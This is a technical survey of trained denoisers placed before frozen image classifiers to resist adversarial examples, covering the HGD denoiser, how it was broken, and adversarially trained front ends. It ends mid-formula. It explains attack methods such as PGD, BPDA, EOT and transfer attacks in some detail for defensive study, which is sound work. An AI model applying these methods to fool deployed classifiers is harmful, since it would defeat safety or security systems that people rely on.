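# Trained denoisers in front of frozen image and text classifiers as a defence against adversarial inputs

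## Why put a denoiser in front of a classifier, and how its robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture's colour values and returns a label such as "panda". An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier returns a wrong label, although a person sees no meaningful change. One family of defences leaves the classifier unchanged and places a second network, a denoiser, in front of it. The denoiser tries to remove any alteration from the picture and passes the result to the classifier.

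Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for such networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a classifier give a photograph a label of their choosing, and produced pictures that looked unchanged but were labelled "ostrich". On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable, but adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large made it wrong every time. Many examples built against one network also fooled another with a different design or different training data. The problem remains unsolved after a decade of work. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no single defence covers every kind of attack.

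### Perturbation budgets

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to an input, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the change.

The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any single colour value. Image files usually store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, a value of 120 may become anything from 116 to 124, and every other value in the image may change by as much at the same time. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) uses this budget on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used as a standard test. A budget of 8/255, often written as 0.031, doubles the range.

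The ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports results for an ℓ2 budget, ε, of 127/255, or about 0.5. An attacker could use the whole budget to move a single colour value by 127 steps out of 255. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour picture 224 pixels square, the same budget moves each value by a third of a step. Moving every value in that picture by 4 steps gives an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1, twelve times the budget. A robustness score therefore means little without its norm and its ε. Attacks on text swap characters or words, which have no such scale, so work on text has to define its budgets differently.

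Papers on these defences often report clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the system labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a specified attack has altered those inputs within the budget.

### The pipeline, and the case for a frozen classifier

We write f for the pretrained classifier and D for the denoiser, or front end. The defended system outputs f(D(x)) for an input x. D returns an image with the same dimensions as its input, so f needs no modification. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) use the same notation.

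The classifier f is frozen, meaning its weights never change, but it can still be used to train the denoiser D. A defender with access to f can run the denoised image through it, measure how far the output is from the desired one, and backpropagate the error through f to update only D.

There are two other ways to harden a pretrained classifier. Full adversarial training, as described in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), trains all the classifier's weights on inputs that an attack has just altered. Internal adapters keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of new parameters inside the classifier, such as low-rank matrices (LoRA), adapter layers or soft prompts.

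The plainest reason to leave f unchanged is the computation needed to make it robust. Adversarial training has to generate new attacks during training, and Liao and colleagues note that it also needs more passes through the data. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to label clean inputs, so the robust model may also have to be larger. A company that serves one model to many customers may want to offer a robust version too, but Salman and colleagues point out that it may not want to maintain, retrain and validate two models separately. They also consider the customer of a paid image-recognition service, who has no access to the weights and so cannot retrain the model. A front end is one of the few defences available to that customer.

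Putting a denoiser D in front of a classifier f changes the attacker's problem less than one might hope. D and f together form a classifier with its own weaknesses, and an attacker can target that combination instead of f alone.

### How the attacks work

Most attacks rely on gradients. Training a network uses a loss, a number that is large when the answer is wrong, and asks how each weight should move to reduce it. An attacker holds the weights still and asks how each colour value should move to increase the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a fast method of this kind, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every value by the full budget in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. For an ℓ∞ budget the update is

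xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

Here y is the correct label, L the loss, ∇ₓ L its gradient with respect to the input, and α the step size. The operator Π clips any value that has strayed more than ε from the original picture. With ε at 8/255 and α at 2/255, each colour value moves two steps up or down per round, whichever direction raises the loss, and never ends more than eight steps from where it began. To attack a defended system, one replaces f(xₜ) by f(D(xₜ)) and lets the gradient run through both networks. (Liao and colleagues use the same three letters for their "pixel guided denoiser", which has nothing to do with the attack.)

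Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. PGD therefore became the usual test of robustness, but it can overstate how robust a model is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced overstated results to the fixed step size, which often makes the search stall, and to the usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks towards zero when the classifier is very confident. On one model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, rounding turned almost the whole gradient into zeros. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made PGD far more effective.

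Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps and halve them when progress slows; one of these uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the classifier's logits. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They recommend AutoAttack only as a "minimal test" for new defences.

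*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is the fourth component, designed for attackers who can only send queries and read the score of each class. It first covers the picture with faint vertical stripes. It then picks a square patch at random, changes its colours as much as the budget allows, and keeps the change only if the correct class's score falls relative to the others. The patches shrink as the search proceeds. Because the method uses no gradients, it is immune to gradient masking, in which gradients mislead the attacker although adversarial inputs still exist. Other query-only attacks read only the final label.

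Two further techniques repair gradients that a defence has made useless. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for defences with a component that has no usable derivative. The attacker runs the real component when computing the answer and substitutes a simple, differentiable stand-in when computing the gradient. For a denoiser the stand-in can be trivial. A good denoiser changes its input very little, so D(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat D as if it did nothing:

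∇ₓ f(D(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = D(x)

The stand-in's gradient makes each step of the attack slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but the errors matter little over many steps. The stand-in has to be used only for the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the model's output, the attack became far weaker or failed. Attacking a denoiser that is an ordinary neural network doesn't require a stand-in, because the denoiser's true gradient is available.

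Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. If a defence adds random noise or picks a random transformation each time, one gradient reflects one draw and may point the wrong way for the next. The attacker computes the gradient for n independent draws r₁, …, rₙ and follows the average:

∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ f_rᵢ(x)

The price is n times the computation per step. An attacker can combine EOT with BPDA and feed the result into PGD.

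### Who has access to what

"White-box" ordinarily means access to a network's weights and gradients, and "black-box" means access to its answers only. The terms cause confusion in work on front ends because they can describe the attacker's or the defender's access, to either the denoiser or the classifier.

| Source | Term | Whose access | What that party has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | white-box | attacker | classifier and defence with all weights, but not the random draws at test time |
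| Liao and colleagues | white-box | attacker | the classifier; the attack ignores the denoiser |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | black-box | attacker | class scores in reply to queries |
| Salman and colleagues | white-box | defender | the classifier's gradients while training the denoiser |
| Salman and colleagues | black-box | defender | the classifier's answers only |

The defender's access to the classifier is independent of the attacker's. A customer can train a denoiser for a service without seeing the service's weights, and a careful evaluation may still assume that the attacker has the weights of both the denoiser and the classifier.

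An attacker's access to the model is also different from awareness of the defence. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguished three attackers. The first does not know that a defence exists, the second knows the defence and its parameters, and the third knows how the defence was trained but not its trained weights. Later papers call the first attacker's method an oblivious attack. It targets the classifier f alone, and the denoiser then processes the resulting input. An adaptive attack targets the whole pipeline. Liao and colleagues concede in a footnote that their own "white-box" attacks are oblivious under this definition. Athalye and Carlini reply that security against oblivious attacks "is not useful", since any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. They add that the oblivious attacker was defined only to show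 that some defences fail even against an extremely weak attacker.

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and rebuild it, to turn adversarial digits back into clean ones. The autoencoders corrected at least 90% of the errors, even when the digits were made to fool a classifier not used in training the autoencoders. But when Gu and Rigazio attacked the autoencoder and classifier together, the pair was easier to fool than the classifier alone. For a convolutional network, the average distortion needed fell from 0.095 to 0.038. They suggested that the autoencoder, trained without regard to classification, had added blind spots of its own.

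Meng (2017), in *MagNet*, put an autoencoder in front of an unmodified classifier, added detectors that reject suspicious inputs, and accepted that an attacker who knew all the parameters would defeat the defence. To counter this, Meng proposed training many autoencoders and choosing one at random, which raised accuracy under a strong attack from 0 to 80% as long as the attacker could not predict the choice. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders, built examples that fooled all of them, and found that these also fooled MagNet 99% of the time on digits and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. The attack needed larger changes than one on the bare classifier, with a mean ℓ2 distance on CIFAR-10 of 0.45 rather than 0.30. Keeping the front end's weights secret therefore offers little protection if an attacker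 can train a similar one.

### Measured and proved robustness

Since then nearly every new defence has come with an adaptive evaluation, though often not a good one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke all of them with existing techniques, although almost all had been tested adaptively by their inventors. Those earlier tests often reused an attack that had beaten a previous defence without adjusting it to the new one. The paper's conclusion that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" now looks too strong. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked language models from early 2025 to break published defences unaided, and one agent succeeded on 13% of the real-world defences and a stronger model on 21%.

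Empirical robust accuracy, which is measured by running attacks, is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. It counts the inputs on which the attacks tried so far have failed, and a better attack may lower it. A defender who claims robustness has to rule out every attack, because an attacker needs only one that works.

Certified robustness is a proof that no change to an input within a certain distance, called the certified radius, can alter the system's answer. Each input has its own radius. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, provides this radius for denoiser front ends. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that the system labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. No future attack within that radius can push accuracy below this figure, but the guarantee holds only for the norm in which the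 proof measures distance, and it does not cover larger changes.

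## The guided denoiser that won a 2017 contest and was broken in 2018

In 2017 Liao and colleagues at Tsinghua University won an international contest with a denoiser for ImageNet photographs, which they named the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD). It stood in front of Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier whose weights stayed frozen. The denoiser lowered accuracy on clean images by half a percentage point and seemed to withstand perturbations of 16/255. Within months of the contest, two other groups reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to zero, one with perturbations of 4/255 and the other with perturbations of 2/255.

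### A network that predicts the perturbation

Gu and Rigazio's earlier autoencoders had cleaned small pictures of digits, but a photograph has more fine detail than an autoencoder's narrow middle layer can carry. When Liao and colleagues put a convolutional autoencoder in front of Inception v3, accuracy on clean images fell from 76.7% to 58.3%.

They replaced it with a U-net, a design first used to segment medical images. Five blocks of convolutional layers shrink the picture step by step and extract coarser and coarser features, and four more blocks enlarge the result again. At each resolution a shortcut carries fine detail straight from the shrinking path to the enlarging one. The network's output is an estimate of the perturbation, dx̂, which the front end subtracts from the attacked picture x*:

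x̂ = x* − dx̂

Predicting a small correction to an image is easier than reconstructing the whole image, because a network that outputs zeros already leaves the image unchanged. With the U-net in front of the classifier, accuracy on clean images was 75.3%.

For training, Liao and colleagues took 30,000 clean images, thirty from each ImageNet class, out of about 1.28 million available. They ran seven attacks on each image, producing 210,000 attacked images. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method and versions of it that take two, four or eight smaller steps. The attacks targeted Inception v3 and two other public classifiers, singly or together, with perturbation limits between 1/255 and 16/255. None of these classifiers had a denoiser in front of it, so no training image contained a perturbation designed to get past one.

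### Error amplification

The first version of the U-net learned from a pixel loss, the ℓ1 distance between the clean picture x and the denoised one:

L = |x − x̂|

On test images attacked at 16/255 with Inception v3 as the target, the U-net removed more than 60% of the noise, reducing the average distance to the clean image from 0.0437 to 0.0164. Yet the classifier's accuracy fell slightly, from 14.4% with no defence to 13.8% with the U-net. The autoencoder left more than twice as much noise in the same images, but accuracy with it was 36.7%.

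To find out why, Liao and colleagues ran clean and altered versions of 30 images through Inception v3 and compared the two at every layer. For an altered picture x_p, the relative error at layer l is

E_l = |f_l(x_p) − f_l(x)| / |f_l(x)|

where f_l(x) is the output of that layer. After pixel denoising the error was small at the input and grew from layer to layer. At the top it was nearly as large as for the attacked picture that nobody had cleaned, and much larger than for a picture with random noise. Liao and colleagues call this error amplification.

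A simplified case shows how a small perturbation can have a large effect on a classifier. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of n colour values, with weights of equal size. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight changes the score in proportion to nε. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so they change the score in proportion to √n · ε. For a colour picture 224 pixels square, which has 150,528 values, the attack is about 388 times as effective as random noise. If a denoiser removes 62% of the perturbation evenly, the remainder is still nearly 150 times as effective as full-strength random noise. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had proposed that adversarial examples exist because small changes add up in this way.

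The remedy was to measure the error inside the classifier instead of in the pixels:

L = |f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)|

Liao and colleagues tried three forms of guidance. The feature-guided denoiser compares the outputs of the classifier's last convolutional layer for the clean and denoised pictures, and the logit-guided one compares the logits, the raw class scores. Neither needs labelled images, because the clean picture supplies the target. The class-label-guided denoiser needs labels because it minimises the classifier's ordinary classification loss on the denoised picture. In all three, training passes the error back through the frozen classifier and updates only the U-net.

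The table gives accuracy on 10,000 test photographs. The baseline is ensemble adversarial training, which retrains Inception v3 on attacked images made using several other networks.

| Defence | Clean | Attacks using Inception v3, 4/255 | Attacks using Inception v3, 16/255 | Attacks using Inception v4, 4/255 | Attacks using Inception v4, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
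| Pixel-guided | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Feature-guided | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Logit-guided | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| Class-label-guided | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |

The pixel-guided and logit-guided denoisers share an architecture and a training set, so the jump from 13.8% to 69.2% comes from the loss alone. The logit-guided denoiser also worked on classes it had not seen in training. Liao and colleagues trained a version on 750 of the 1,000 classes, and it still reached 65.7% on the other 250 in the 16/255 column for Inception v3. The denoiser also worked in front of a different classifier.

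In the table, Inception v3 behind the class-label-guided denoiser did better on pictures attacked at 4/255 (75.8%) than on clean ones (74.9%). This should have caused some suspicion, because an attack should not make a picture easier to classify. Both attacks in those columns were also in the training set, so the most likely explanation is that the denoiser had learned to recognise and use traces of these particular attacks.

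### A denoiser that adds noise

Liao and colleagues found that the guided denoiser's output images differed more from the clean originals in pixel values than the attacked images it was given did.

They then plotted the predicted perturbation against the true one, value by value. A perfect denoiser would give a line with a slope of 1. The pixel-guided denoiser's slope was below 1, so it removed only part of each change. The logit-guided denoiser's slope was above 1 and its points were widely scattered, so it overcorrected and added new errors.

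The pixel-guided denoiser failed partly because it corrected too little. When Liao and colleagues doubled its correction, accuracy in the 16/255 column for Inception v3 rose from 13.8% to 50.8%, and clean accuracy fell to 73.7%. The 50.8% is still well short of 69.2%, so the direction of the correction must matter as well as its size.

"Denoising" is therefore a misleading word for what HGD does. The U-net learns a correction fitted to a classifier and a set of attacks. Its loss has no term for the pixels, so it can add any amount of visible noise as long as Inception v3's upper layers respond as they would to the clean picture. The output may not be close to the original photograph, and a person might well prefer the attacked version. This also weakens the intuitive argument for putting a denoiser in front of a classifier, which is that it restores the picture and so leaves nothing for the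 attacker to exploit.

### The contest

Google Brain organised the contest for NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describe the rules. Teams submitted programs that attack pictures or programs that classify them, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 secret images. Budgets varied at random between 4/255 and 16/255. The attackers could neither inspect the defences nor send them queries. A defence d received the average

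score(d) = (1 / |A|N) Σₐ Σₖ [ d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ ]

where A is the set of attacks, N the number of images, and the bracket is 1 when the defence labels the attacked image a(Iₖ) correctly and 0 otherwise.

HGD came first of 107 defences with a score of 0.9532, and the runner-up scored 0.9235. The winning entry was more elaborate than the system in the table, averaging the logits of four classifiers, each behind its own feature-guided denoiser. Two of the four classifiers had also undergone ensemble adversarial training, so the score reflects a combination of defences. One of those two, an Inception-ResNet v2, was also entered without a denoiser as the organisers' baseline and scored 0.7729.

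These rules suited a denoiser trained on ready-made attacks. An attacker who cannot see the defence has to build perturbations against publicly available classifiers and hope that they transfer. Liao and colleagues had trained their contest entry on such perturbations, most of them from repeated attacks on seven or eight public classifiers at once. The team also won both attack tracks, and its untargeted attack used almost the same eight classifiers. In addition, 65 of the 156 submitted attacks were targeted, meaning they tried to produce one specific wrong label, and such attacks transfer much less well.

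Averaging across attacks hid the failures that remained. The published point totals imply that 145 attacks counted towards the defence scores, so a single attack could lower a defence's score by at most 0.7 percentage points. Kurakin and colleagues also calculated each defence's accuracy against its worst attack, which was 11.8% for HGD. The best defence by that measure kept 53.6% and had finished 24th in the contest. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), this defence made random changes to each picture before passing it to the baseline classifier, and it kept that accuracy even against attacks built with full access to the baseline's weights.

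*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) tested the 2017 winner under a harsher rule, which counted an image as correct only if the defence labelled it correctly under all five of the contest's best attacks. The winner's accuracy was 0.04%, or 13.4% without the two attacks that hurt it most. The test allowed perturbations of up to 32/255, twice the contest's limit, which put a denoiser trained at 16/255 at a disadvantage. But an ordinary ResNet-152 given full adversarial training, also at 16/255, scored 43.1% under the same rule with all five attacks.

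### The break

HGD's paper reports robustness to both "white-box" and "black-box" attacks, but both kinds were oblivious to the denoiser. In the white-box columns, for Inception v3, the attacker has the classifier's weights but ignores the denoiser, as the paper states in a footnote. In the black-box columns, for Inception v4, the attacker has neither the weights nor knowledge of the denoiser.

The attacks were also weak, as each took only one or four gradient steps. The undefended classifier still labelled about 14% of the images correctly under the attacks using Inception v3, and 41% to 61% under those using Inception v4. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) reduced an undefended ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 0% with a perturbation of only 2/255 by running PGD properly.

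Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, were the first to attack HGD's denoiser and classifier together. They rebuilt the defence and confirmed the original result, measuring 75% accuracy under an attack computed on the bare classifier with a perturbation budget of 2/255. Since the denoiser is differentiable, they could then run PGD on both networks at once, which reduced accuracy to 0% at the same budget.

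They call such a gap obscurity, meaning the true worst-case risk minus the risk that a particular attack reveals. HGD's obscurity to the oblivious attack was at least 75 percentage points. Running the attack for longer would not have closed the gap, because the attack was optimised to fool the bare classifier f, and even a perfect adversarial example for f need not fool the pair f(D(x)). Uesato and colleagues suggest asking, before trusting a robustness figure, whether the test would have found adversarial examples if there were any, and for HGD one could have answered no without running an experiment.

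Athalye and Carlini repeated the exercise a few weeks later on the code and trained weights that HGD's inventors had released, so a faulty copy can't explain the result. They ran unmodified PGD through the denoiser and classifier at 4/255, and accuracy fell to 0%. The attack also succeeded every time when they aimed it at a wrong label chosen at random for each picture. HGD has no component that blocks gradients, though its inventors had not used those gradients, and it makes no random choices, so the attack needed neither BPDA nor EOT.

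The fully adversarially trained ResNet-152 in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* kept 39.2% accuracy at 16/255 against 2,000 steps of targeted PGD by an attacker with all its weights. Its clean accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 78.9% for the same network with normal training. HGD lost only half a point of clean accuracy, but it had no robustness to an attacker with the same access, even for perturbations a quarter as large. Liao and colleagues had proposed, as future work, generating the attacks while the denoiser trains.

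### Whether black-box attacks are the realistic ones

Liao and colleagues justified their choice of tests by arguing that white-box attacks are less likely in real systems, so defence against black-box attacks matters more in practice. The argument has some merit, because a company that runs a classifier on its own servers doesn't hand out the weights, and outsiders may know little about what happens to a picture before it is classified. Uesato and colleagues credit HGD with real progress against black-box attacks, and Kurakin and colleagues take the contest as evidence that denoising can work against them.

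Athalye and Carlini object that a black-box attacker may well know which defence is in place and lack only its exact parameters. Such an attacker can train a similar denoiser and attack that, as Carlini and Wagner had already done against MagNet. HGD's tests with Inception v4 do not cover this case, because they used an attack computed on a classifier with no denoiser.

Attackers have since defeated the denoiser without even knowing it was there. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) observes that defended classifiers rely on different parts of a picture from undefended ones, so a perturbation tuned closely to an undefended classifier tends to fail against a defended one. The paper proposes attacking many slightly shifted copies of the picture at once, which an attacker can approximate with little computation by blurring the gradient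 before each step. The resulting perturbations are smoother and less specific to one network.

The experiments used four public classifiers, a perturbation budget of 16/255, and no queries to the defence. The fast gradient sign method, which had supplied much of HGD's original training data, fooled the contest-winning version on 4.9% of images. The momentum method, with which HGD's own team had won the attack tracks, fooled it on 38.6%. Randomly resizing and padding the image during the attack raised this to 57.7%, and also blurring the gradient raised it to 82.6%. The attacks improved this much within about eighteen months of the contest, without any new information about the denoiser.

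By 2026, attacks computed on a single public classifier could defeat HGD. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) computed dozens of attacks on a ResNet-50 and tried them on several defences, including HGD and an adversarially trained classifier. HGD did much better against a plain repeated gradient-sign attack, which succeeded 5.9% of the time against it and 39.7% of the time against the adversarially trained classifier. The strongest attack, which averages over many random transformations of the picture and small perturbations, reversed the order, succeeding 98.1% of the time against HGD and 60.9% against the adversarially trained classifier.

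## Front ends trained against attacks on the whole pipeline

The attacks used to train HGD all ignored the denoiser. The natural fix is to attack the denoiser and classifier together while the denoiser trains, which several groups have tried since 2019. On small images, the resulting front ends preserve some accuracy against an attacker who knows the whole pipeline, often about as much as adversarial training of the classifier would.

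### The objective and one training step

Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, looks for classifier weights that keep the loss low under the worst perturbation within the budget. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, kept the formula but changed which weights may move. With θ for the classifier's weights and φ for the denoiser's, the objective is

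min_φ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L( f_θ(D_φ(x + δ)), y ) ], with θ fixed

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation δ that harms the pipeline most. The defender can adjust only φ to solve the outer minimization.

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues start each training step by running ten rounds of PGD on a batch of clean images, with a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. Each round passes the images through the denoiser and then the classifier, and backpropagates the gradient of the loss through both networks to the pixel values. The attacked images then go through the pipeline once more, and the loss is backpropagated through the frozen classifier to update the denoiser's weights. Because each update changes the denoiser, the earlier perturbations are out of date and PGD has to be run again for the next batch. HGD instead used a fixed set of 210,000 attacked images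 throughout training.

PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so a denoiser can lower its training loss either by resisting perturbations or by making its gradients less useful to PGD, which then misses harmful perturbations. The latter happened with one front end trained for a single epoch. Testing with the same PGD used in training can't show which has happened, so the test attack should be stronger and preferably also of a different kind.

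### Autoencoders from 2019

Li and colleagues used a small convolutional autoencoder for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a U-net like HGD's for CIFAR-10. Training on attacked images alone lowered accuracy on clean ones, so for CIFAR-10 they added a second loss term that penalises changes to clean images.

On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the pipeline kept 94.8% accuracy under PGD aimed at both networks. A version of HGD that Li and colleagues trained for comparison kept 1.3%, and a classifier with full adversarial training kept 97.2%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 89.2% for the bare classifier to 63.5% with the front end, and accuracy under adaptive PGD was 43.6%. Full adversarial training did better on both measures, with 71.1% and 48.2%. The defended pipeline kept 62.8% accuracy under an oblivious attack, so an evaluation like HGD's would have overstated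 its robustness by 19 percentage points.

Even the 43.6% is probably too high. The test used 1,000 images and the same PGD settings as training. The undefended classifier still scored 10.4% under this attack, whereas a properly run PGD attack at 8/255 normally reduces an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to zero or nearly zero.

Li and colleagues also tried the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the label. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the pipeline's accuracy to 0.2% and the adversarially trained classifier's to zero. On MNIST, the pipeline's accuracy was still 82.7%, which they interpret as substantial robustness to ℓ2 attacks. But they don't state a limit on how far the attack could change an image, and an attacker without a limit can turn a 3 into an 8. If there was no limit, the search failed on the 82.7% of images still classified correctly,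 and a better search would have succeeded.

Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders*, used the same objective but trained one U-net for three frozen CIFAR-10 classifiers. In their method, Adversarially-Trained Autoencoder Augmentation, they picked a classifier at random at intervals during training, attacked the U-net and that classifier together, and updated the U-net. The training attack was again ten-step PGD at 8/255. For the test, they ran the attack for twenty steps from each of ten random starting points and counted it as a success if any of the ten worked. This test is stronger than Li and colleagues', but it uses the same kind of attack as the training.

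| Classifier | Adversarially trained, clean | Adversarially trained, PGD | Frozen with shared front end, clean | Frozen with shared front end, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 81.5% | 45.9% | 80.1% | 45.3% |
| VGG-19 | 72.0% | 39.7% | 78.2% | 42.9% |
| Small five-layer network | 69.5% | 36.4% | 79.6% | 45.2% |

The front end matches adversarial training to within about a point for the ResNet and is clearly better for the two weaker classifiers. Part of the reason must be size, since Mądry and colleagues found that small networks lack the capacity for robust classification, and the U-net adds capacity. A fairer comparison would be with an adversarially trained classifier as large as the U-net and the small network combined.

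Vaishnavi and colleagues checked for gradient masking. They tried two attacks designed for their autoencoder. One added the autoencoder's reconstruction error to the loss that PGD maximises, and the other pushed the image's compressed representation towards that of another class. Neither broke the defence. They also measured accuracy under ordinary corruptions such as random noise, because earlier work had found that defences relying on masked gradients do not improve it. The front end did about as well as adversarial training for the ResNet and better for the other two classifiers. The corruption results are only indirect evidence against gradient masking, and a gradient-free attack such as Square would have been a more direct check. They acknowledge that adversarially trained models can remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack, including query-based ones, and leave this to future work.

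### What a reconstruction loss adds

The objective contains no term that keeps the denoiser's output close to a natural picture. When Vaishnavi and colleagues trained with the classification loss alone, the autoencoder turned digits into patterns that no person could recognise, although the classifier labelled them correctly. They then added the squared distance between the cleaned image and the original:

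J(φ) = L( f_θ(D_φ(x + δ)), y ) + λ ‖D_φ(x + δ) − x‖²

With both loss terms, the output looked like digits again. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, the classification loss alone gave 68.3% robust accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack with 50 random starts and a budget of 0.2. Both terms together gave 64.0%, and the reconstruction loss alone gave 21.9%, a weak result like that of Liao and colleagues' pixel-guided denoiser. An adversarially trained classifier scored 62.2%. Adding the reconstruction loss to the classification loss therefore lowered robust accuracy under this attack by about four points. It also made the front end work much better with a classifier it had not seen in training, but this benefit disappeared on CIFAR-10.

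Norouzzadeh, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Robustification of Pre-Trained Classifiers*, combined the same two aims in an image-to-image translation network, which turns one picture into another of the same size. One part of its loss rewards faithful reconstruction, and the other rewards correct classification when an attack targets the whole system. They report higher empirical robust accuracy than denoised smoothing. Their front end also needs only one pass per picture, while denoised smoothing has to classify many noisy copies. But only denoised smoothing comes with a certificate, so the higher accuracy doesn't show which system is safer.

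### A front end for a classifier that is already robust

Zhou, Wang and colleagues found in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) that most front ends make a robust classifier less robust, which they call the robustness degradation effect. A ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 scored 44.1% under AutoAttack at 8/255. With HGD or either of two other front ends before it, accuracy fell to between 16.4% and 18.5% when AutoAttack targeted the whole pipeline.

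They traced part of it to training on examples made without the denoiser, a problem HGD also had. Retraining HGD and another of the front ends on attacks through the whole pipeline, with their original losses, improved both considerably, but the classifier still did better without them. The attacks also targeted the denoiser. In images attacked through the whole pipeline, the average ℓ1 distance from the clean picture rose from 7.5 before the front end to 18.7 after it.

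Their own method, joint adversarial training based pre-processing, changes both the attack and the loss. The training attack ignores the labels. It looks for the perturbation that most changes the output of one of the classifier's internal layers, because attacks that maximise the classification loss can teach a defence to recognise that particular attack. The front end's loss then combines

- the pixel distance between the cleaned attacked picture and the original;
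- a classification loss that also penalises confidence in the most likely wrong class;
- the distance between the internal features of the cleaned attacked picture and those of the cleaned original, with more weight on pictures that the pipeline already finds hard.

Despite the word "joint", the main version updates only the front end.

The tests went well beyond the training attack and included 40-step PGD, AutoAttack and a combination of BPDA with PGD, all with access to both networks. Under AutoAttack, the pipeline's accuracy was 43.3%, far above that of the three older front ends but just below the 44.1% of the classifier on its own. The same front end gave similar results with three other adversarially trained classifiers. Clean accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.3 points, and accuracy under PGD fell by nearly two points each time. The method therefore removes the harm that a front end does to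 a robust classifier, but it adds hardly any benefit. The 43.3% also does not show that this front end could protect a fragile classifier, because the classifier was already robust without it.

### The limits set by a brittle classifier

Suppose that the frozen classifier's label stays the same within a distance r of the cleaned picture D(x). The pipeline is then safe from every perturbation within the budget ε if

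‖D(x + δ) − D(x)‖ ≤ r whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

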